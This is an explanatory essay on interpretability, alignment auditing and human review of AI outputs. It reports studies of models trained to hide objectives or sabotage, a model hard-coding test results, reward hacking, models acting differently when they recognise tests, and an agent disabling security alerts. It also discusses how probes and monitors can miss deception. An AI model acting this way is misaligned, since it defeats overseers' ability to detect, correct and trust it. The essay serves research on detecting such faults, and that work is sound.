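probability of dishonesty = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the labelled examples. Probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation, but they can learn shortcuts, as the X-ray networks did. If most of the dishonest examples are about money, the probe may detect talk of money rather than dishonesty.

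Researchers use circuit tracing to try to connect features into a sequence of steps. For example, the feature for self-employment might strengthen one for unstable income, which makes the model more likely to write "risky". A researcher can test this account by suppressing the feature for unstable income and checking whether "risky" becomes less likely. This test of cause and effect is an important advantage over reading a chain of thought, but such accounts are usually incomplete. Another commenter on Nanda's essay estimates that the best explanations of this kind account for only 20–50% of the small parts of a model they are meant to explain.

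A newer approach, which Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found tractable, translates activations into text. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could ask the oracle what the lender's model was representing when it reached the applicant's occupation. The oracle's written answer would be easier to use than a list of features, but it may be fluent and still wrong because a language model wrote it.

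### Looking for planted faults

The best way to test these methods is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people who haven't been told what it is can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, even by exploiting that system's flaws, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

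This suggests that access matters, but the successful teams had several advantages at once. A team that finds suspicious documents in the training data may not need to understand the model's activations. Four teams are too few to measure how much each method contributed, and the same people cannot play the game again once they know the answer.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit as often as researchers like. A single agent found the objective planted by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of several agents raised this to 42%. Another of their agents held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

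AuditBench extended this work to its 56 models and 13 sets of tools. The investigator, a small model named Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the target in every run, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
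| Chat and many raw-text prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Chat and many samples in which the target wrote the user's part of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words the investigator's tools supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

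The three best sets of tools needed no access to the model's inner workings. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

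One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised the number of successful runs to 14, and two of the text-only tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used activations helped to find this, but when the researchers had the model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

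The investigator sometimes missed a problem even with the right clue. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming input and output, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These scores probably understate how much interpretability tools can help better investigators. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. However, the benchmark was easier than a real audit in some ways. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses, while a real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour may also leave clearer traces in its activations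 than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training.

Anthropic tested the audit it uses before releasing new models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. The researchers conclude that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

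Three successes are weak statistical evidence for that conclusion. An audit with only a 37% chance of catching each saboteur would still catch all three about 5% of the time, so the results are compatible with an audit that misses more than half of such models. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test does not cover the deceptive models that worry Amodei.

### Using internals to check a safety test

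Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment that used internal measurements to check a test the model had passed. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested.

In a technique called steering, researchers record a model's activations on pairs of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test. They then take the difference between the activations and add or subtract it while the model runs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work as a case where this simple method worked better than complex ones.

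The 8% rate shows that the 0% rate was unreliable, but it does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The true rate could be higher if the steering only partly removed the model's recognition of the test, or lower if the steering also disturbed other processes and made the model behave badly for reasons unrelated to testing. Researchers can check for such disturbances by subtracting random patterns of the same size and comparing the results.

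*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary by Akulakov, describes emotion probes that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview during training. A representation labelled "desperation" rose before the model started to hack its reward and fell after the hack succeeded. Akulakov compares this to emotional coping. But the same pattern would appear if the probe responded to a task's difficulty, which also ends when the model finds a way to pass. To show that the representation causes hacking, researchers would have to suppress it and find that the model hacks less often.

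Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 Google listed probes among the safeguards that run while Gemini 4 Argon is in use. He also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, though he finds the evidence mixed on how much this matters. Checks like the one on Sonnet 4.5 will therefore probably become more important.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

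The case for looking inside models is that a deceptive model can give testers reassuring answers, but faking its activations would presumably be harder. Amodei makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers now learn of a jailbreak only when someone finds one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge it has.

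Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that people who hold this view apply an "isolated demand for rigor". They rightly point out that models can fool behavioural tests, but they assume that interpretability has no equally serious problems. Superposition and the errors of existing tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that is not deceptive.

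The hardest problem for Nanda is proving that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would tell researchers something definite, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure. One commenter suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception hidden in it. Nanda agrees that this might help, but he doubts that it is practical and worries about what could emerge from many small mechanisms that each make sense on their own.

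Another commenter argues for examining models' internals. If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test, further analysis of that behaviour cannot tell them apart, but a difference in their activations might. This is a good reason to measure internals, though it does not address Nanda's objection. He doubts only that anyone could interpret the difference with high reliability, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

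Probes are the most promising candidate for routine use. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself a "big convert" to them because they are simple and they work. When a commenter on his essay mentioned a deception probe that was 95–99% accurate, he replied that he would be "shocked" if probes reached more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

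Even a probe that is 99% accurate may not be enough when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 99% of deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, the probe will catch 99 of them but also flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. That may be acceptable if another model can examine each alarm with little compute, but an alarm alone could not justify withdrawing a model from use.

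An alarm may also fail to convince anyone else. Another commenter, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, doubts that internal evidence could persuade outsiders that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. A company that withdrew a profitable model because of a probe would face the same doubts from its own managers. Its case would be stronger if the probe had led testers to a situation in which the model visibly deceived someone.

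Nanda proposes combining imperfect methods that fail for different reasons. In his 2025 essay he considered reading chains of thought an easier first step than interpretability, though a commenter replied that future models may reason in ways people cannot read. If behavioural tests missed 20% of dangerous models and internal measurements missed 30%, the two together would miss only 6% if their failures were independent. If every model that escaped the behavioural tests also escaped the internal measurements, the combination would still miss 20%. AuditBench gives some reason for caution, because on the model sceptical of AI regulation, the tools that used activations found only what text-based tools were already finding in 15 out of 16 runs.

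## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Most experiments have found that explanations do little to help people spot an AI system's mistakes, and several found that explanations make people follow the system's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. If a bank gives its loan officers a faithful explanation of every credit score, this protects applicants only if the officers make better decisions because of it. Rules on human oversight rely on the officer to read the explanation, understand it, recognise when the score is wrong, and override it. If the officer succeeded at each step 80% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, they would correct only about 41% of the model's errors (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

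### Reading and understanding

An explanation that is too long can make errors harder to find. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looked for mistakes in language models' chains of thought. They complained that the text was repetitive and badly organised, and they lost track where the model corrected itself or changed direction. To check a step, some searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

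People may also prefer explanations that are less useful for finding errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a language model's answers in six formats, from a bare answer to a plan that the model then carried out. They planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong, and they often reported high trust but little willingness to check. A company that chose its explanations by surveying users could therefore pick a format that makes errors harder to find.

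### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who understand a model are better at correcting it. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

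Participants who saw the workings of a two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than participants with an eight-input black box followed theirs, although they would have done better to accept its predictions.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it far too high. Participants who could see the reason for this mistake corrected it less than those who could not. If seeing the workings made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

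Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The participants were not professionals, and they used only one kind of model. The researchers themselves used the model's readability, since they designed the strange apartments after seeing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. A readable model may therefore help an engineer looking for its weaknesses more than an operator judging one case after another.

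### Clinicians with biased models

Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models. A random half also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

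| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps explaining its predictions highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could have alerted clinicians to the fault. The heatmaps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. On the best estimate, clinicians with a biased model and an explanation still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

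Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A bright patch over a bone does not show a doctor that the model is reacting to age. A plain warning that the model gives almost everyone over 80 a high score for pneumonia might have worked better, but someone would have had to discover the bias first.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the predictions brought it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

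### More trust and better-placed trust

An explanation can increase people's trust in an AI, so that they accept its advice more often, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Many early studies could not separate these two effects because the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people who saw its advice and explanations 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they could not tell when it was wrong.

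In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve the results either.

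For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The averages don't show this because they combine the two effects. Book reviews were an exception. People could usually see the AI's mistakes without help, and explanations improved their accuracy on those mistakes by about 5%.

Language models can write explanations that are much more persuasive than a set of highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but they led people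 to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of about 25 people each. The rejection rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

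| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. People who read the one-sided argument accepted more of the wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but they also accepted many more of the right ones, so false trust was lower with the argument (43.9%) than without it (47.3%). A bank that cares most about wrong outputs getting through should therefore measure the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers reject.

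People also judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with a model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Omissions were the hardest flaws to detect. This is a particular problem for chains of thought, which often leave out the factor that changed the answer. People can also become more confident after seeing an explanation without becoming more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen.

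### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance over AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain would be less than one point. In the most reliable studies the effect was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while in those with a high risk of bias it was 0.28. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others, and counterfactual explanations had an estimated effect of −0.02.

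In an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one example, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. If so, human review would work best where the reviewer is better than the model, which will be true of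 fewer tasks as models improve.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this view is too pessimistic. They reanalysed the same experiments and found that few had told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants had both explanations and feedback, humans and AI together did better by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range included zero.

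This makes sense, because people can hardly learn which explanations point to an error if they never find out which outputs were wrong. But none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them might account for the result. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants beat the AI, but they did equally well without explanations. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback and found no gain in accuracy. In lending, feedback is slow for approved loans and usually never comes for refused ones.

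### Designs that may work better

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. Suppose a language model summarises loan files and one summary in 20 contains a serious mistake. An officer who takes 10 minutes to check each summary spends 200 minutes for each mistake found. Linking every statement to the page it came from would reduce that to 10 minutes if each check then took 30 seconds. A feature attribution doesn't speed up checking in this way, because an officer who reads that debt contributed −0.4 to a score cannot look up whether the score is right.

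Sources seem to help in practice. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones. But readers cannot tell from a link alone what the summary left out.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the model's advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate every price before they learned about the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes about as well as those who saw a black box, so deciding first may remove a harm that explanations cause without making the explanations useful. Deciding first also takes longer, since the officer has to assess every application in full.

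In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides, 53% of the time compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. Each figure rests on fewer than 100 judgements, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues tried a similar design, in which the AI also explained its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with doubtful advice, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because they still had to work out the right answer themselves. People in both experiments also saw the AI's answer. A stricter design would withhold it and show only the evidence for each option.

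The evidence for deciding first and for two-sided arguments comes from people recruited online rather than professionals making real decisions. Even the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues diagnosed written cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent how organisations use AI. Real reviewers know more about their work than online participants, but they also face pressures that experiments leave out. For example, a loan officer may have to explain to a manager why they rejected the AI's advice.

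### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

The AI Act's oversight duties and the FDA's exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations both depend on people being able to question an output. The experiments suggest that giving reviewers an explanation and the power to overrule the system is not enough to ensure they catch its errors.

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also questioned human review as a way to control generative AI. They considered it inadequate to have a person check individual outputs, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process in which they use AI, just as they would have before they adopted AI.

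Part of the problem is the volume of outputs to review. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of 1,000 outputs needs 50 hours. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants raised this kind of problem with the Bank of England in February. AI agents add to the volume because they may take many actions for each task. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that having a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

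A reviewer with enough time can still make the results worse. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these errors but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new errors and raises the total to 105. The review might still be worthwhile if the 40 corrected errors were the most harmful ones, and an applicant may be entitled to a human hearing regardless of its effect on accuracy. But a regulator who counts the review as a safeguard against error needs to know how many errors reviewers introduce as well as how many they correct.

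A bank can measure how often its reviewers catch the model's errors by mixing test applications with known right answers into their ordinary work, and removing them before anyone acts on the decisions. If the model's output is wrong in 100 of these cases and reviewers catch 60, the true rate for similar cases is probably between 50% and 70%. Including cases where the model is right would show how often reviewers overturn good decisions. To see whether explanations help, the bank could give them to a random half of its reviewers. It could also tell reviewers afterwards which errors they missed, feedback they rarely get from lending itself.

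## How explanations and tests combine in a case for safety

Even if a bank measured its model's errors, counted how many its reviewers caught and found out whether explanations helped them, it would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough to use. Some writers argue that good test results are enough to decide this. Others argue that test results are a poor guide to untested situations unless someone can explain why the model behaves as it does. Both sides take some of their best examples from medicine.

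### The argument that testing is enough

The argument has three premises:

1. A system is safe if using it causes no more than an acceptable amount of harm.
2. Harm is an outcome, and people can observe and count outcomes.
3. Nobody has to know what produced an outcome in order to count it.

If these are true, testers can establish that a system is safe without explaining how it works.

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not fully explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that they prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *Believing in Black Boxes* (McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compares explaining a medical AI model to mechanistic reasoning, in which a doctor expects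 a treatment to work because of what she knows about the body. Evidence-based medicine generally gives such reasoning less weight than controlled trials. McCoy and colleagues conclude that explainability matters only as a means to things like better performance and trust.

Medicine also has examples of good explanations that led doctors to do harm. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The explanation was wrong about whether patients would live longer, and researchers discovered this only by counting deaths.

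### How AI models differ from medicines

As O'Brien and Edelman point out, a drug stays the same, while a company may keep retraining its AI model. Suppose a lender needs two years to see whether borrowers repay, and its supplier updates the model every three months. The results will apply to a model that is eight versions old. The lender can compare the old and current models' decisions on the same applications in an afternoon. But where the decisions differ, it has no repayment record for the current model.

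The conditions of use also change faster for AI systems than for drugs. Human bodies respond to aspirin in much the same way from one decade to the next, but a recession can change who applies for credit within months. Language models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do. Drug researchers hide from patients and doctors who is receiving the real drug, because people who know may behave differently. Testers of language models try to hide the test from the model as well, but they often fail.

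Drug trials depend on theory as well. Researchers use biology to choose a dose and to decide whom to exclude and which organs to monitor. Doctors then use it to extend the results to other patients. If the kidneys remove a drug from the blood, a doctor will give less of it to someone with kidney failure, even if the trial included no such patients. Long before anyone knew how aspirin relieved pain, doctors knew a good deal about how the body absorbs and removes it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large neural network will respond to an unfamiliar input.

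Around 1980, some 80 years after aspirin went on sale, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. They found the link by comparing sick children with healthy ones, without understanding the mechanism, which counts in favour of measuring outcomes. But a harm this rare would not have shown up in a trial of ordinary size, just as 1,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

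London anticipates part of this problem and would limit each AI system to the specific tasks it has been validated for. With that restriction, the argument is convincing for a model that detects card fraud, whose mistakes soon come to light. It is less convincing for a credit model, because nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Nobody can list all the tasks of a general-purpose language model, so the restriction is hard to apply there.

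### The argument from untested cases

The case for requiring explanations starts from the gap between the conditions of a test and the conditions of use:

1. Tests cover only a few of the situations in which people will use a system.
2. A test result supports a claim about an untested situation only if there is reason to expect the same behaviour there.
3. An explanation of why the system behaves as it does can provide that reason.

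On this view, anyone who claims that a system is safe beyond the tested conditions needs an explanation of its behaviour.

Developers accept that tests cover few situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. One of its central research questions is how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Knowing why an AI agent misbehaved helps engineers decide what to test next. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts. By OpenAI's account, the agent had taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. If so, engineers should test for similar mistakes wherever an agent could read an instruction too broadly. For example, an agent that a bank has told not to email customers might switch off fraud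 warnings. But if the agent had been trying to escape monitoring, engineers should test it wherever it is monitored, whatever its instructions. The action would look the same in the logs in both cases, so engineers can't choose between these tests from the logs alone.

However, the argument's premises show only that an explanation can provide a reason to expect the same behaviour in untested cases, not that nothing else can. A lender that tests a random sample of the applications it receives can generalise to the rest by statistics alone, as long as its applicants do not change. It can also limit the damage in untested cases by capping every loan at, say, €5,000, so that no single bad approval can cost it more than that. The limit on capital savings that the FSI paper suggests for banks works in a similar way.

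Experience with earlier models may also give reason to trust a test. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that scored better on one of its tests also tended to behave better in real use. That is a reason to trust the test for comparing models, even if nobody knows why the scores carry over. The test was less accurate at predicting how often a given model would misbehave. Somewhat to OpenAI's surprise, models that did a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model believes a test is measuring helps explain the gap, so the researchers needed some account of the model's reasoning to make sense of the test.

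Explanations can also fail to hold in new situations. The newsletter essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes a model that estimates a patient's risk of disease. LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of one case, might report that two blood measurements mattered most for this patient. If the model's estimate depends on how those measurements combine with age, and few of the copies varied the age, LIME will miss this. A doctor who used the explanation to predict the model's estimates for older patients would be wrong. An explanation can extend a test result to a new situation only if it describes something about the model that stays the same there.

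### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a logistic regression. But another model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

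The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied this care to the people who needed it.

The rule would have improved the model's score in a test on held-out patients. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. The hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. The model predicts a risk of 5% for the patients with asthma, which matches the hospital's records. If the hospital acts on that prediction and sends them home, 200 of every 1,000 die instead of 50.

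The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same rule, since it was trained on the same data, but nobody found the rule inside the network. They could have tried to correct the network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that the readable rules had not revealed, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression for use with patients.

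In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model, of the type now called an explainable boosting machine, on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It too lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma. It did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they also received faster or more intensive care. The model was about as accurate as the less readable ones in the comparison, and its developers could simply remove the contribution from asthma. Cases like this support Rudin's preference for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

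The test was flawed because its data recorded who died under the hospitals' existing care, whereas the hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home. A randomised trial would have answered that question, but it would have put patients with asthma at risk, and a tester who looked only at average results might have missed the harm to them. The readable rule revealed the danger before anyone was sent home.

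Doctors could recognise the rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse and knew how hospitals treat patients with both. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood protein, they might have taken it for a discovery.

### When an explanation is evidence of safety

An explanation is evidence that a system is safe only if it would probably have looked different if the system were unsafe. The asthma rule meets this standard because a model that had learned the true danger of asthma would have raised the predicted risk instead of lowering it. The letter telling a newcomer that her credit history is too short does not, because she would get the same letter whether 95% of people like her repaid their loans or only 50% did.

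Attention maps, which show how heavily a language model weighs each part of its input, often fall short too. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* cites a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that 28–48% of the most heavily weighted features influenced the prediction in the opposite direction to the one a reader would assume. A map highlighting the word "asthma" could look the same whether the word raised or lowered the predicted risk.

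How much an explanation should change anyone's mind depends on how often the method flags faulty systems and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose that 10% of systems have a hidden fault, and that an explanation method flags 60% of the faulty systems and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Faulty | Sound | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 100 | 900 | 10% |
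| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Clean report | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of a fault after a clean report = odds before × (share of faulty systems that pass ÷ share of sound systems that pass)

Here the odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. The fraction is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 18. If the method passed faulty and sound systems equally often, the fraction would be 1 and the chance of a fault would stay at 10%, however detailed the explanation was.

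Some methods provide much better evidence of danger than of safety. Suppose a method flags only 5 of the 100 faulty systems and never flags a sound one. Any system it flags has a fault, but a system it doesn't flag still has a 9.5% chance of having one, down from 10%. Reading a model's rules may be like this. Finding the asthma rule was a good reason to stop, but a hospital that reads through a model and notices nothing odd has learned much less.

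Selective reporting weakens the evidence. If a company runs three methods like the one in the table, each making its mistakes independently, and publishes only a clean result, 78% of faulty systems and 99% of sound ones will have at least one clean result to publish. A reader who knows about the selection should put the chance of a fault at about 8%. Training a model against a method weakens the evidence further. If the method then flags only 15% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones, the company will see far fewer flags, but the chance of a fault after a clean report will be 9.5%.

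Tests have to meet the same standard, so if a model recognises every safety test, passing those tests is no evidence that it is safe outside them.

A test adds most to an explanation when the two miss different faults, as with the imperfect methods that Nanda would combine. Suppose the 760 systems with clean reports, 40 of which are faulty, also take a test that catches 60% of faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. If the test's misses are independent of the explanation method's, 16 faulty and 684 sound systems will pass, and the chance that a passing system is faulty will fall to 2.3%. If the test catches only faults that the explanation method had already flagged, all 40 faulty systems will pass, and the chance will remain above 5%.

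The main objection to this calculation is that nobody knows the real numbers. Researchers can estimate how often a method flags faulty systems by planting faults, as Anthropic has done in its audits, but natural faults may be harder to find. The share of systems with a hidden fault is mostly a guess. If it were half, the clean report in the table would still leave a one-in-three chance of a fault. The standard is useful even without numbers, because to meet it a company must describe what its explanation would have looked like if the system had been dangerous. A company that cannot do so should not offer the explanation as evidence.

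### Where each kind of evidence enters a safety case

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build a safety case for AI in industrial machinery. They start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divide that claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly confirm each. They also have to justify each division, since a case can fail because a claim is missing. An assessor should be able to examine each part separately without retesting the whole system.

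For an AI system, the hard step is turning a safety requirement into something measurable. Locherer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the "semantic gap", the lack of a written specification of which output should follow from which input. The table shows how a lender might break down the claim that its credit model is safe enough for online loans under €5,000 in 2027.

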